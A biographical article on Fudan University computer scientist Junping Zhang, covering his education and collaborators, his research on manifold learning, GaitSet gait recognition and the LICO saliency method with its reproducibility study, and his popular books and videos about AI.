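# Junping Zhang: career, research and public writing on artificial intelligence

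## Education, university posts and students

Junping Zhang (张军平) is a computer scientist and professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Most of his research is about getting computers to interpret images and video, including long-running work on identifying people by how they walk. Since 2018 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI) for the general public, in books, essays and short videos.

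Machine learning means building programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Pattern recognition means assigning images, signals or other data to categories, such as deciding whose face a picture shows. Computer vision means extracting information about the world from images and video. The fields overlap heavily. A program that identifies a person walking in security camera footage belongs to all three, since it takes in video, picks one name out of many, and now learns to do so from examples.

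### Education

Zhang came to these subjects from automation, the branch of engineering that deals with self-regulating machines and processes. According to a short biography in *GaitSet* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on gait recognition that Zhang co-wrote, Zhang received a bachelor's degree in automation from Xiangtan University in 1992 and a master's degree in control theory and control engineering from Hunan University, in Changsha, in 2000. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state by measuring what it does and correcting it. Zhang then received a doctorate in "intelligent system and pattern recognition" from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2003.

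The biography does not cover the eight years between Zhang's first and second degrees. *做科普、当博主，“斜杠”教授不走寻常路* (2026), a profile in Fudan University's newspaper, dates Zhang's interest in neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections) to that decade. The interest therefore began before the doctorate and long before the boom in such networks during the 2010s.

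The biography doesn't name Zhang's supervisor or give the thesis title. The oldest publications listed in X-MOL's *张军平*, an undated profile on a Chinese website that indexes researchers, date from 2004, the year after the doctorate. Jue Wang is a co-author on two of them, one about recognising faces and the other about modelling freeway traffic. The face paper uses manifold learning, a family of methods for finding a simple, low-dimensional shape on which complicated data lie. Wang may therefore have supervised a thesis on manifold learning, but this is a guess, because Wang could instead have been a colleague.

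Another senior figure in Zhang's career is Lu Ruqian (陆汝钤), a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Fudan profile describes Lu as a teacher Zhang respects, but the Chinese word for teacher, *laoshi*, is also a common courtesy title for older academics, so this does not show that Lu supervised Zhang's doctorate. There is stronger evidence for Lu's connection with Zhang's workplace.

### Posts at Fudan

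The biography in *GaitSet* lists Zhang as a professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science since 2011. He may have arrived or been promoted that year, as the biography lists no earlier post. Its only two dates between 2003 and 2011 concern the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. He became a member in 2005 and an associate editor of its magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2009.

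Within the school, Zhang and his students gave their address in *GaitSet* as the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing. According to Fudan University's *第二届人工智能研究前沿研讨会（FAIRS）* (2020), the programme of an AI workshop that the laboratory ran, Fudan set up an "open laboratory" for intelligent information processing in April 2002 to recruit Lu Ruqian. In October 2003, the city's science and technology commission approved plans to turn it into a municipal key laboratory. A panel of experts endorsed the plans in January 2004, and a second panel accepted the finished laboratory on 25 September 2005, its official founding date.

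By 2020 the laboratory had more than 40 permanent researchers, working on subjects from machine learning and computer vision to bioinformatics, robotics, financial data and blockchain. This range made it more like a large part of a computer science faculty than a team with one programme. Its director at the time was Shuigeng Zhou, who works on big data, AI and bioinformatics. In the same year, Fudan admitted the first students to a new undergraduate degree in AI.

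The school's place in the university then changed. Fudan University's *Fudan announces four new innovation colleges* (2024) set out a plan for colleges tied to the industries Shanghai counts as leading: integrated circuits, biomedicine and AI. One of the four was for computing and intelligence, and all were to admit undergraduates from that summer's college entrance examination. Fudan University's *Fudan Advancing Its New Engineering Disciplines and Offering English-taught Postgraduate Programs* dates the full launch of the colleges, by then six, to 2025. Zhang's college is called 计算与智能创新学院 in Chinese, literally "innovation college of computing and intelligence". Its English name, used in the same source and in Fudan University's *Exploring Fudan’s English-taught AI degree* (2026), is College of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence.

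It is less clear when Zhang himself changed affiliation. His X-MOL profile, which includes papers up to 2024, lists him under the old school. The university newspaper listed him at the new college in May 2026, as did the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai in its coverage of a talk he gave that September, *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (2026). He supervises doctoral students and teaches a course in image processing.

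X-MOL lists Zhang as deputy director of the hybrid intelligence committee of the Chinese Association of Automation, a national learned society, but gives no dates for the post. Hybrid intelligence is the study of systems in which people and machines work on a problem together and make up for each other's weaknesses. Zhang's publications on the subject include a 2023 paper on vehicles that combine human judgement with a language model.

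### Citation record

Counts of Zhang's papers can include work by other people with the same name. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists several 2024 papers on hyperspectral images (pictures that record many narrow bands of light, often taken from satellites) together with a study of Alzheimer's disease from the Fudan group. The hyperspectral papers share no co-authors with X-MOL's list of Zhang's work, so they almost certainly belong to a different Junping Zhang. The combined dblp list has at least 146 journal articles, while X-MOL lists a little over 100 papers of all kinds for the Fudan professor.

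TopSciNet, a website that ranks researchers by citations, has a record titled *Zhang, Junping* that is specific to Fudan, with a date on each set of figures. The h-index in the table is a rough measure of sustained influence. A researcher has an h-index of 36 if 36 of their papers have at least 36 citations each.

| Data for | Citations | Without self-citations | h-index | Rank in AI and image processing |
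|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,234 | 3,986 | 29 | 7,001 of 356,955 |
| 2024 | 5,224 | 4,897 | 32 | 6,890 of 399,064 |
| 2025 | 6,643 | 6,243 | 36 | 5,387 of 458,615 |

Zhang's 2025 rank is in about the top 1.2 percent of the field, up from about the top 2 percent two years earlier. Self-citations make up 6 percent of total citations, so they hardly affect the rank.

In computer science, the first name on a paper usually belongs to whoever did most of the work, and the last to the senior researcher who led it. TopSciNet counts 80 papers on which Zhang is first, last or sole author, and in 2025 these accounted for 2,710 of the 6,643 citations. The other 59 percent went to papers with his name in the middle. One of these is *GaitSet*, on which Zhang is third of four authors in the 2019 conference version and fourth of five in the journal version. He was the corresponding author, the person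 who answers for a paper, but a count by author position gives him no credit for it, so such counts are a limited measure of his contribution. The figures are still consistent with someone who works mostly through a group.

X-MOL lists nearly 5,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 33 for Zhang. These figures are probably several years old, because the summary that contains them mentions three papers in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, while the list below it has five. Google Scholar also counts more kinds of document than most citation databases, so its totals are not directly comparable with TopSciNet's.

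### Students and collaborators

The *GaitSet* biographies identify some of the students. Hanqing Chao, the first author, took a bachelor's degree at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2016 and a master's in computer science at Fudan in 2019. Yiwei He came from Nanjing Audit University and finished the Fudan master's in 2018. Kun Wang, who joined for the journal version, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University and finished in 2020. The biographies name no supervisors, but Zhang was the only author who was a professor in the School of Computer Science, so he very likely supervised them.

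So master's students did much of the work on the paper. Yiwei He seems to have been the first of the three to study gait recognition. In 2018 he and Zhang published a Chinese-language survey of deep learning methods for gait recognition, and in 2019 he was first author of another gait paper in an IEEE journal.

The evidence on Jian Pu, Hongming Shan and Zhizhong Huang is the order of names in X-MOL's list of papers, which doesn't give anyone's academic position. Pu first appears in 2009, on a paper about sharpening low-resolution images, and took part in the group's early gait research. After 2012 he is absent from the list until 2021, when he appears on two papers, one of them about gait. From 2022 he is often listed last, on papers about predicting the paths of vehicles and about learning from graphs (data made up of points and the links between them).

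Shan's entries follow a similar pattern. In 2016 he was first author on two papers with Zhang about representing and classifying images, and in 2018 on a Chinese survey of dimension reduction, which means describing data with fewer numbers. By 2021 he was regularly last author, especially on medical imaging papers. The likeliest explanation for both moving from first or second author to last is that they are former students who now lead their own research, but the list is not enough to confirm this.

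Huang appears later, from 2020, and was soon first author on several papers about simulating how a face ages, recognising the same face at different ages, and sorting images without reliable labels. On most of them, Shan is the last author and Zhang is listed in between. Huang was probably a student of the group, and if so, Shan and Zhang may well have shared his supervision.

Jianfeng Feng, the last author of *GaitSet*, was a senior colleague from another part of Fudan. He is a mathematician trained at Peking University who works on neuroscience, mental health and brain-inspired AI, and he heads Fudan's institute for brain-inspired intelligence. The two, or at least their departments, had been in contact for some time before the paper. In Fudan University's *复旦大学计算机学院张军平教授关于机器学习工作的进展交流* (2016), Feng's institute advertised a talk by Zhang on machine learning, transport and biology for 15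 November 2016.

Zhang tends to work with each of the other regular co-authors on particular subjects. Jue Wang co-wrote another article with Zhang in 2010, on using manifold learning to visualise data. Zhi-Hua Zhou worked with Zhang on face recognition in 2004, and again in 2011 on measuring how well manifold methods preserve the structure of the data they simplify. Fei-Yue Wang and Zhang have worked mainly on transport, publishing a survey of data-driven transport systems in 2011 and writing about intelligent vehicles in 2023. James Z. Wang co-wrote seven papers with Zhang between 2016 and 2023, on fleeting facial expressions, counting people in crowds, correcting rainfall forecasts and judging the beauty of photographs.

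Uwe Kruger wrote at least eight papers with Zhang from 2008 to 2019. Some are about principal curves, which are smooth lines drawn through the middle of a cloud of data points. Others are about forecasting wind power and setting the dose of coagulant, a chemical used to treat water. Forecasting and dosing problems like these are familiar to automation engineers, which suggests that Zhang's training in the 1990s stayed useful.

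### The advice books

Zhang has written two books that, according to Fudan University, share lessons from guiding graduate students. Posts and Telecom Press in Beijing published the first, 《高质量读研：教你如何写论文、做科研》 (roughly, "High-quality graduate study: teaching you how to write papers and do research"), in 2021. A sequel, 《高质量读研2》, followed.

Zhang's one remark about academic writing in the same profile was that research papers have a fixed structure and a limited vocabulary. He was contrasting them with popular science, where, he said, every point has to give the reader a reason to go on. Someone who sees papers that way could reasonably think that a handbook can teach a student to write one.

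## Research: from the shape of data to recognising people by their walk

Zhang's early research was about finding manifolds, the smooth shapes that data points can form, and using them to recognise people. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so a computer can treat it as a single point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space represents an image that would look like static. Photographs of one face, taken while the head turns slowly from left to right, lie along a curve, which is a simple manifold, because only the angle of the head changes.

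### Manifold learning

One of the best-known ways to do this is locally linear embedding (LLE), which Sam Roweis and Lawrence Saul introduced in 2000. *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants* (2020), a tutorial, divides it into three steps:

1. For each data point, find its nearest neighbours by straight-line distance.
2. Find the weights that best rebuild each point as a mixture of its neighbours.
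3. Find new points, in a space with far fewer dimensions, that the same weights rebuild as closely as possible.

In symbols, the second step chooses weights w to minimise the sum over all points of ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ‖², where the weights for each point add up to 1. The third step keeps those weights and chooses new positions y to minimise the sum of ‖yᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ‖². An extra rule fixes how spread out the new points must be. Without it, the program could reduce the sum to zero by putting all the points in the same spot, which would be useless.

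Suppose the photograph of a head at 20 degrees lies roughly halfway between those at 10 and 30 degrees. The weights for these two neighbours are then about 0.5 each, so LLE places the photograph about halfway between them on the new line. Because the neighbourhoods overlap, the whole series ends up in order of head angle, though nobody gave the program any angles.

LLE alone is not enough for face recognition because it ignores whose face is in each picture, and the biggest differences between photographs often come from pose or lighting. In *Unified Locally Linear Embedding and Linear Discriminant Analysis Algorithm (ULLELDA)*, Zhang, Shen and Zhou (2004) combined LLE with linear discriminant analysis, an older technique that uses labels identifying the person in each picture to find directions in which pictures of the same person are close together and pictures of different people are far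 apart.

The other 2004 paper, *Nearest Manifold Approach for Face Recognition* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2004), went to a conference in Seoul that May. As its name implies, the approach compares a new face with whole manifolds, not just with individual stored pictures. This matters when the new picture shows an unfamiliar angle, because it may be far from every stored photograph of the right person but still close to the curve that runs through them.

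Carrying weights from one space to another can also help sharpen images. X-MOL's list of Zhang's work includes a 2009 paper on this use, called "neighbor embedding", in which a program rebuilds a small blurry patch as a weighted mix of similar blurry patches, then applies the same weights to the sharp versions of those patches. In face recognition, neural networks that learn their own features from huge collections of labelled faces have since displaced methods like the two from 2004.

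### Gait templates and the Chrono-Gait Image

Gait recognition works at a distance and needs no cooperation from the person, so it can help when a camera is too far away to capture a usable face. Chao and colleagues, who developed the group's GaitSet system, list crime prevention and forensic identification as applications. For the same reasons, it can be used to track people without their consent. Shen, Yu and colleagues warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) that privacy concerns grow as the technology improves.

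Many systems first reduce each video frame to a silhouette, a white body shape on a black background. This removes the colour and texture of clothes, though not their outline. A sequence of silhouettes is still a lot of data, and before deep learning it was hard to extract useful features from it. Researchers therefore combined the sequence into one image, called a gait template. The standard template, the Gait Energy Image, is the average of the silhouettes over a walking cycle. The torso appears bright and the legs a grey blur, which shows where the legs moved but not when.

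In 2010, Zhang and four colleagues tried to restore the missing timing information with the Chrono-Gait Image. Their program traces the outline of the body in each frame, colours it according to its moment in the stride, and overlays the outlines in a single image, where the colours preserve some of the timing. A leading journal published a longer version in 2012.

The alternative skips the template and gives a neural network the frames in order. This keeps more detail, but Chao and colleagues objected that such networks need more computing power and are harder to train. In the 2021 version of their paper, they added that accuracy falls sharply if frames are missing or the camera's frame rate differs from that of the training videos.

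### How GaitSet works

GaitSet, which the group released in 2018 and presented at a conference early in 2019, discards the frame order that the Chrono-Gait Image had tried to preserve. It treats a walk as a set of pictures, in the mathematical sense of a collection with no order. Chao and colleagues pointed out that each stage of a stride has a distinctive silhouette, so someone could put the shuffled frames of one stride back in order just by looking at them. The order is also much the same for everybody, so by this argument it does little to tell one person from another.

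The system takes silhouettes of 64 by 44 pixels. A convolutional network, a type of neural network that picks out local visual patterns, separately turns each silhouette into numerical features. A step called set pooling then merges the features of all the silhouettes. The researchers tried averages, medians and more elaborate combinations, and chose the maximum, which was simple and nearly always among the best.

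If three frames have the features (2,5), (4,1) and (3,3), the pooled result is (4,5), because 4 is the largest first number and 5 is the largest second number. The order of the frames doesn't matter, and adding a fourth frame with features (1,2) would change nothing. The method can therefore accept any number of frames, including frames from different videos, but it does not directly record how quickly one pose follows another.

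GaitSet next cuts the pooled features into horizontal strips to describe different heights of the body separately. It uses the full height, then halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes 31 strips. A second branch of the network, which also draws on features from earlier layers, supplies another 31. All 62 together form one long description of the walk. To identify someone, the program measures the straight-line distance from this description to those of known people and picks the nearest.

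Those distances are useful only if training has made them small for walks by the same person and large for walks by different people. The training penalty for each comparison is max(0, 0.2 + s − d), where s is the distance between two walks by one person and d is the distance to a walk by somebody else. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, because the other person's walk is only 0.1 further away and the required margin is 0.2. The 2021 version trains the network to identify the people in the training set, then refines it with this penalty.

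### Test results

The group tested GaitSet on two public collections of video. CASIA-B has 124 people, filmed from 11 angles between the front and the back. At each angle there are six ordinary walks per person, plus two with a bag and two in a coat or jacket. In the main test, the group trained the network on 74 people and tested whether it could recognise the other 50. They used only ordinary walks as reference videos and left out comparisons between videos from the same angle. OU-MVLP has 10,307 people and 14 angles, but only two walks per person at each angle and no variation in clothing or bags.

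The figures below are rank-1 accuracies, the share of test walks for which the system's first guess was correct. The "earlier best" column gives the highest older result that Chao and colleagues cited in 2018 for the same test.

| Test | Earlier best | GaitSet, 2018 | GaitSet, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B, normal walking | 94.1% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| CASIA-B, with a bag | 72.4% | 87.2% | 90.8% |
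| CASIA-B, in a coat | 54.0% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| OU-MVLP, all angles | 35.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

GaitSet improved accuracy on normal walking by less than one percentage point, and by 2021 a rival method was about as accurate, at 96.0%. The gains were large when people carried bags or wore coats. They were larger still on OU-MVLP, but the only earlier result for all 14 angles came from a small template-based network from 2016 and was easy to beat.

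The researchers tested the effect of treating a walk as a set by feeding the same network either a set of silhouettes or a single averaged template. In 2018, the set raised accuracy from 80.4% to 91.3% for normal walking and from 40.8% to 67.1% for people wearing coats. With the better training of 2021, Chao and colleagues found smaller gaps, of about 6 and 19 points. They explained the set's advantage in two ways. Pooling after feature extraction preserves more detail than averaging the raw silhouettes, and a set provides far more training images, with 3,840 silhouettes in one training batch against 128 templates. The experiment is good evidence that sets beat averaged templates, but it doesn't show that order is useless, because it didn't test the same network with the frames in order.

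Treating frames as a set also worked with patchy footage. With only seven frames per walk, the 2018 system still reached 82.5% accuracy for normal walking, and its accuracy levelled off at around 25 frames, about one full walking cycle. Ten frames from one angle gave 87.7%, while five frames from each of two angles 90 degrees apart gave 93.7%, probably because a side view best shows the length of the stride and a front or back view best shows the sway of the body.

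Recognising people in coats remained the weak point and did not improve between 2018 and 2021. Chao and colleagues noted that a coat changes the outline of the whole body and hides the movement of the limbs, and that the training data included few walks in coats. The number of people in the training data also mattered. When the 2018 network was trained on only 24 people, its accuracy for people in coats was 40.9%.

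### Later methods and tests outdoors

Later methods have surpassed these scores. By 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, the best methods exceeded 93% on CASIA-B in a very difficult test with changes of appearance, and reached 98.3% on OU-MVLP. Some test walks in OU-MVLP have no matching reference video, so no system can identify them correctly. Excluding those walks raises GaitSet's score from 87.9% to 94.1%, which implies that no system could score above about 93% with them included. The 98.3% must therefore exclude them, so GaitSet was about 4 points behind on OU-MVLP, not 10.

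Recognising people by their walk is much harder in footage from outside the laboratory. On GREW, an outdoor collection with more than 20,000 people, the best methods of 2023 scored just over 70%. People in ordinary street video walk behind obstacles, appear at different sizes and stay in view for different lengths of time, so results from CASIA-B, where volunteers walk in front of fixed cameras, are a poor guide to how a system would perform in a train station.

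Researchers have also returned to the question of order. Two 2023 gait papers from Zhang's own group, one titled "Motion Matters", again focus on movement over time, and *GaitSnippet* (2025) proposes an alternative to both unordered sets and ordered sequences. The claim that order hardly matters has held up less well than the demonstration that a simple network can work without it. Work on uncontrolled footage continues with *DPAGait* (2026), and GaitSet remains a standard reference, cited in papers such as *PolarGait* (2026).

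### LICO and the explanation of image classifiers

GaitSet can identify a person without showing what led to the result. Zhang has also worked on explainable models, which let people see which parts of the input led to the output. For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to mark the regions that most affected the output. Grad-CAM is a popular tool for making them.

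Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, tried to improve these maps by changing how the classifier learns. Zhang is the fourth of the five authors. They reasoned that ordinary training labels carry very little information. The labels "dog", "wolf" and "truck" name three separate categories, but they don't show that a wolf is more like a dog than a truck is. A language model does represent such similarities. LICO therefore uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, and adds two penalties to the classifier's training.

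One of them, manifold matching, returns to the subject of Zhang's early papers. For each image i in a training batch, the program turns its distances D to all the images into proportions:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₛ exp(−Dᵢₛ/τ)

Here τ sets how quickly the proportions fall with distance. If τ is 1 and the distances are 0 (from the image to itself), 1 and 2, the proportions are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program calculates proportions for the images' text descriptions in the same way, and penalises the classifier when the two sets differ. If "dog" is nearer to "wolf" than to "truck" in the text descriptions, pictures of dogs should end up nearer to pictures of wolves.

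The other penalty works inside each image, matching parts of the text with individual feature maps, which are grids showing where the network has detected a pattern. It does this using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. The text model isn't needed after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

Lei and colleagues tested the maps with two scores. For insertion, a program starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels step by step, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the classifier's confidence in the answer rises quickly. For deletion, the program removes the top-ranked pixels, and confidence should fall quickly. The overall score is insertion minus deletion. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, LICO raised the overall score by between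 0.2 and 4.3 points for all five map-making methods that had a baseline for comparison. For Grad-CAM, the insertion score improved from 53.5 to 57.1, but the deletion score worsened from 13.3 to 15.1.

The researchers also ran a sanity check by scrambling the network's learned values. The maps changed, as they should if they depend on those values. LICO helped less with aircraft, where CLIP extracts little meaning from labels such as "727-200".

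A year later, Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tried to repeat the work and mostly failed (*Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, 2024). The table compares the original results with theirs. Each cell has the score without LICO, then with it. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 categories.

| Measure | Lei and colleagues | Fletcher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
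| Grad-CAM overall score, ImageNet | 40.2 → 42.0 | 27.3 → 20.4 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 76.13% → 76.27% | 49.75% → 48.18% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 80.9% → 82.2% | 78.1% → 77.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 with 2,500 training labels | 32.3% → 35.5% | 28.5% → 18.6% |

The ImageNet rows are not directly comparable, because the Amsterdam team trained only once, on a fifth of the data. The public code lacked the training loop and the manifold-matching penalty, and it implemented optimal transport differently from how the paper describes it. The original researchers did not answer the team's questions. Fletcher and colleagues accept that their version may differ from the original in important ways, and conclude only that nobody can reproduce the results from the paper and the public code.

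They also tested the penalties separately. With full training data, manifold matching alone left accuracy unchanged or slightly better, so most of the trouble seems to come from optimal transport. LICO's original gain in ImageNet accuracy was only 0.14 points, so it would be unwise to rely on its benefits until someone reproduces them with complete code.

Even a good saliency map shows only which parts of an image a classifier's answer depended on, such as the head of a bird. The insertion and deletion scores are a reasonable check on that, but the map can't show whether the network used the shape of the beak or the colour of the feathers, or how it combined them. Because LICO retrains the classifier, its maps explain the new classifier and can't show why the old one made a particular mistake.

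A map is not better just because it looks sensible to people. Fletcher and colleagues also measured how well the maps overlapped with the actual object, and found that LICO reduced the overlap from 0.185 to 0.141. This suggests that the maps got worse if the classifier was using the object. But if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water.

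### Other research

Zhang's work on counting people in crowds goes back at least to 2011, and later papers in X-MOL's list deal with crowds of very different densities and with errors in the training labels. The rainfall papers include one from 2021 on correcting systematic errors in forecasts and one from 2023 on predicting rain over the next few hours. In medical imaging, the group has worked on classifying lung nodules and on cleaning up CT scans made with low doses of radiation or distorted by metal in the body. The list stops in 2024, and because other researchers share Zhang's name, it is hard to say which papers from 2025 and 2026 are Zhang's.

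## How Zhang became a public writer on AI

By 2018 Zhang had been publishing research for at least fourteen years. He began writing for the public that year by chance, according to the profile that Fudan University's newspaper ran on 31 May 2026. A reporter from *Science and Technology Daily*, a national newspaper, asked him to explain generative adversarial networks, and he used a character from a martial-arts novel to do so.

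### Left hand against right

The novel was *The Legend of the Condor Heroes* by Jin Yong, which many Chinese people have read or seen on television. Zhou Botong, one of its heroes, spends years confined to an island with nobody to spar with, so he teaches his left hand to fight his right. Zhang told the reporter that the two networks fight and improve each other in the same way.

A generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, has two parts. A generator turns random numbers into fake samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator classifies samples as real or fake. Training adjusts each part in response to the other until, ideally, the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

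Zhang's comparison to a boxing match between two hands gets the central idea right, since both opponents belong to one system and each improves because the other does. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2018), in *生成式对抗网络* ("Generative adversarial networks"), trace the technique to the two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the comparison fits that well enough too.

Zhang's comparison is flawed because Zhou's hands both do the same job, while one network only makes things and the other only judges them. A short explainer from Wenzao Ursuline University of Languages (2019) uses the more common comparison of a forger and the police. It is less fun, but it keeps the two roles separate and has an obvious place for real banknotes. Zhang's version has no equivalent of the banknotes, and without real samples the generator would have nothing to imitate.

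Competition doesn't always improve the networks, either. A review from the same year, *生成式对抗网络及其计算机视觉应用研究综述* (2018), lists failure to converge and a tendency to collapse among the technique's problems. In a typical collapse, the generator produces little besides a few kinds of fake that the other network fails to detect. Zhang would have known this, since his own group was using these networks. X-MOL's list of his papers includes one from 2019 that applied them to gait and another from 2021 that used them to simulate ageing faces. The comparison with Zhou Botong was still a good introduction for newspaper readers who had never heard of the technique.

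### The 116-year-old woman

The article was well received, and Zhang followed it with 《深度学习，你就是那位116岁的长寿老奶奶》 ("Deep learning, you are that 116-year-old granny"), an essay on ScienceNet (科学网), a Chinese site for science news and blogs. ScienceNet made the essay a headline item, and Zhang began writing regularly for general readers from then on.

Zhang summed up the argument in the 2026 profile by saying that deep learning doesn't need to follow the traditional rules, because it is enough to find one extremely good model. The point of the comparison is presumably that doctors' general advice about living long is sound, but a person who reaches 116 is so unusual that the advice may not explain her, and she may even have ignored much of it.

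The profile does not name the traditional rules of machine learning that Zhang had in mind, but a likely candidate is that a model should not be too flexible for the amount of data. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points, including any errors in them, and then miss the eleventh badly. Large neural networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, yet many do well on new data. Zhang was working on the underlying theory at the time. X-MOL lists papers from 2018 and 2019 on generalisation, or how well a program does on data it was not trained on.

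A weakness of the comparison is that people hear about the woman who reached 116 but not about those who lived the same way and died at 60. They also hear more about the network that broke a record than about the failed attempts before it. Zhang's case is stronger for networks, because anyone with the files can copy a good one and test it on fresh data, whereas nobody can copy a long life. "Just find one that works" is therefore fairly reasonable advice for building a classifier, though poor advice for living to a great age.

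### Five popular books

The Fudan profile names five popular books, apart from the two advice books for graduate students.

| Book | Meaning of the title | Publisher and year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 《爱犯错的智能体》 | "Intelligent agents that love making mistakes" (English title: *Errors Favor Intelligent Beings*) | Tsinghua University Press, 2019 | AI and its shortcomings |
| 《人工智能极简史》 | "A minimal history of AI" | Publisher unconfirmed; before August 2025 | How AI developed |
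| 《人工智能的边界》 | *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence* | Hunan Science and Technology Press, 2025 | What AI can do, what it can't, and its future |
| 《人工智能会超越人类吗？》 | "Will AI surpass humans?" | Unconfirmed; by May 2026 | The question in the title |
| 《人机混合增强智能》 | "Human–machine hybrid augmented intelligence" | Unconfirmed; by May 2026 | People and machines working together |

The Hunan press probably published the history too, since it later asked Zhang for a companion volume. The last two books may be the newest, because they come after *The Bounds* in the profile's list, but Shanghai's Yangpu district (2026) left both out of the author's note in *报名啦！与AI对话未来，读懂身边科技*, its notice for a lecture by Zhang that September. Their subjects in the table are inferred from their titles.

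Zhang is also writing a book on AI and music, with the working title 《音乐人工智能》 ("Music AI"). He sings and plays the guitar, and once rewrote "Mojito", a hit by the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou, as a song about the working life of an AI researcher. This earned him the nickname "the Jay Chou of the AI world".

### How *The Bounds* came about

In 2023, as interest in large language models grew, the Hunan press asked Zhang for a book about AI applications. He thought a book on applications alone would be rather thin and would not give readers a deeper understanding. He proposed to write about AI's boundaries instead, covering what it can do, what it cannot do and where it is going.

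He had already worked on something similar for specialists, a 2023 journal article called "ChatGPT: Potential, prospects, and limitations", which X-MOL lists with Zhang as the last of five authors. The book took almost two years, though Zhang prefers to say it took twenty, because it draws on his whole career in the field.

The cover sets out the three parts in three phrases. "Everywhere" has a comma because Zhang regards the spread of AI as a plain fact, "all-powerful" has a question mark, and "unlimited future" has an exclamation mark. The book has no formulas or code, only examples and cartoons. Zhang hoped the cartoons would attract younger readers, including schoolchildren, but warned that some of the content still takes effort.

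The hardest part to write was a section on Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who became one of the best-known critics of AI in the 1970s. Zhang had to work through Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* and then reconsider it in light of how AI had developed since. The section took longer than any other, though it fills only four pages.

Zhang's first idea for the title also came from Dreyfus. It was 《人工智能的极限》, "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", after the subtitle of Dreyfus's book. Zhang suggested it to Lu Ruqian, the senior computer scientist whom Fudan had recruited in 2002. Lu thought it didn't suit a book that also covered applications and the future, so they considered many alternatives. One listed "wonderful applications, current difficulties and future prospects", which sounded too academic. Another followed a fashion in Chinese book titles, and "The Truth about AI" sounded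 like a television programme about unsolved mysteries.

Zhang finally settled on 边界, "boundary", because a boundary can move. He gave the examples of computers beating people at draughts, chess and Go. In the profile he dates the chess victory to 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997, the year given in Yicai's account of a talk Zhang gave in September 2026. For the English title he chose "Bounds", which can also mean limits, and he joked that in a sense he had kept his original view.

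### Awards and reviews

*The Bounds* was one of the China Good Books (中国好书) annual selections for 2025. Fudan University calls this one of the highest honours in Chinese publishing and says the book was the first popular science title about AI to receive it. The Yangpu notice includes the award but not the claim to be first. Fudan gives no source for that claim, and confirming it would require checking every earlier list and deciding which books count as popular science about AI, so it is safer to treat the claim as the university's own description.

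A second honour came from the China Science Writers Association, which put *The Bounds* on its list of 15 recommended books for 2026, announced at its annual conference. Guangming Online (2026) reported in *2026年度科普阅读推荐书单来了！看看你喜欢哪本？* that the list also included biographies of scientists and books on space, earth science and the history of technology. The article paired *The Bounds* with a book on AI ethics, as two responses to questions about what AI can do and what it should do.

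The longest published assessment is the preface by Chai Hongfeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *Hunan Daily*, a newspaper from the publisher's home province, printed it in August 2025 as *看清技术的边界，才能不被淘汰* (Chai, 2025), roughly "See the boundaries of technology clearly, or be left behind". Chai wrote that AI had been through several slumps since the 1930s, and blamed most of them on researchers who overestimated how fast the field would move. He saw signs of the same optimism in 2025, and thought bloggers were making it worse with false popular science. He hoped that a book covering both the strengths and the weaknesses of AI would give people a more accurate picture.

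Chai praises the book's range, including applications in 15 basic disciplines, and its thorough treatment of what AI still does badly. This is a good account of why someone might want the book, but preface writers seldom criticize, and Chai doesn't. The two awards show that selectors outside Fudan thought well of *The Bounds*, but not how it compares with other books on the subject or whether specialists dispute any of it. No critical review by someone unconnected to the author or publisher has come to light, and one would be more useful than another prize.

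### Face authentication in the bathroom

In 2020 Zhang became one of the first members of a popular science advisory group at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. His best-known video, posted a year later, warned people not to use face authentication while showering. Many banking and shopping apps use face authentication to let people in.

The idea came from his image-processing course, where he was teaching masks. A mask is a grid the same size as a picture, with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The program multiplies every pixel by the number in the same position, so the hidden pixels become 0, which is black. An app can use a mask to show users only their own face, in a circle, while the camera keeps recording the full rectangle.

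If the camera's picture is 1,080 by 1,920 pixels and the circle is 800 pixels across, the circle covers π × 400², or about 503,000, of the picture's nearly 2.1 million pixels. The user sees only about a quarter of what the camera captures, and the hidden part may show much of the user's body.

The hidden part of the picture may never leave the phone, since a careful developer can crop it out before the app sends the image. But these checks need more than a single snapshot. China National Radio (2026) explained in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* that a system first matches the face, then looks for signs of a living person by asking the user to nod, blink or open their mouth. A bank employee told the broadcaster that the bank may also examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth.

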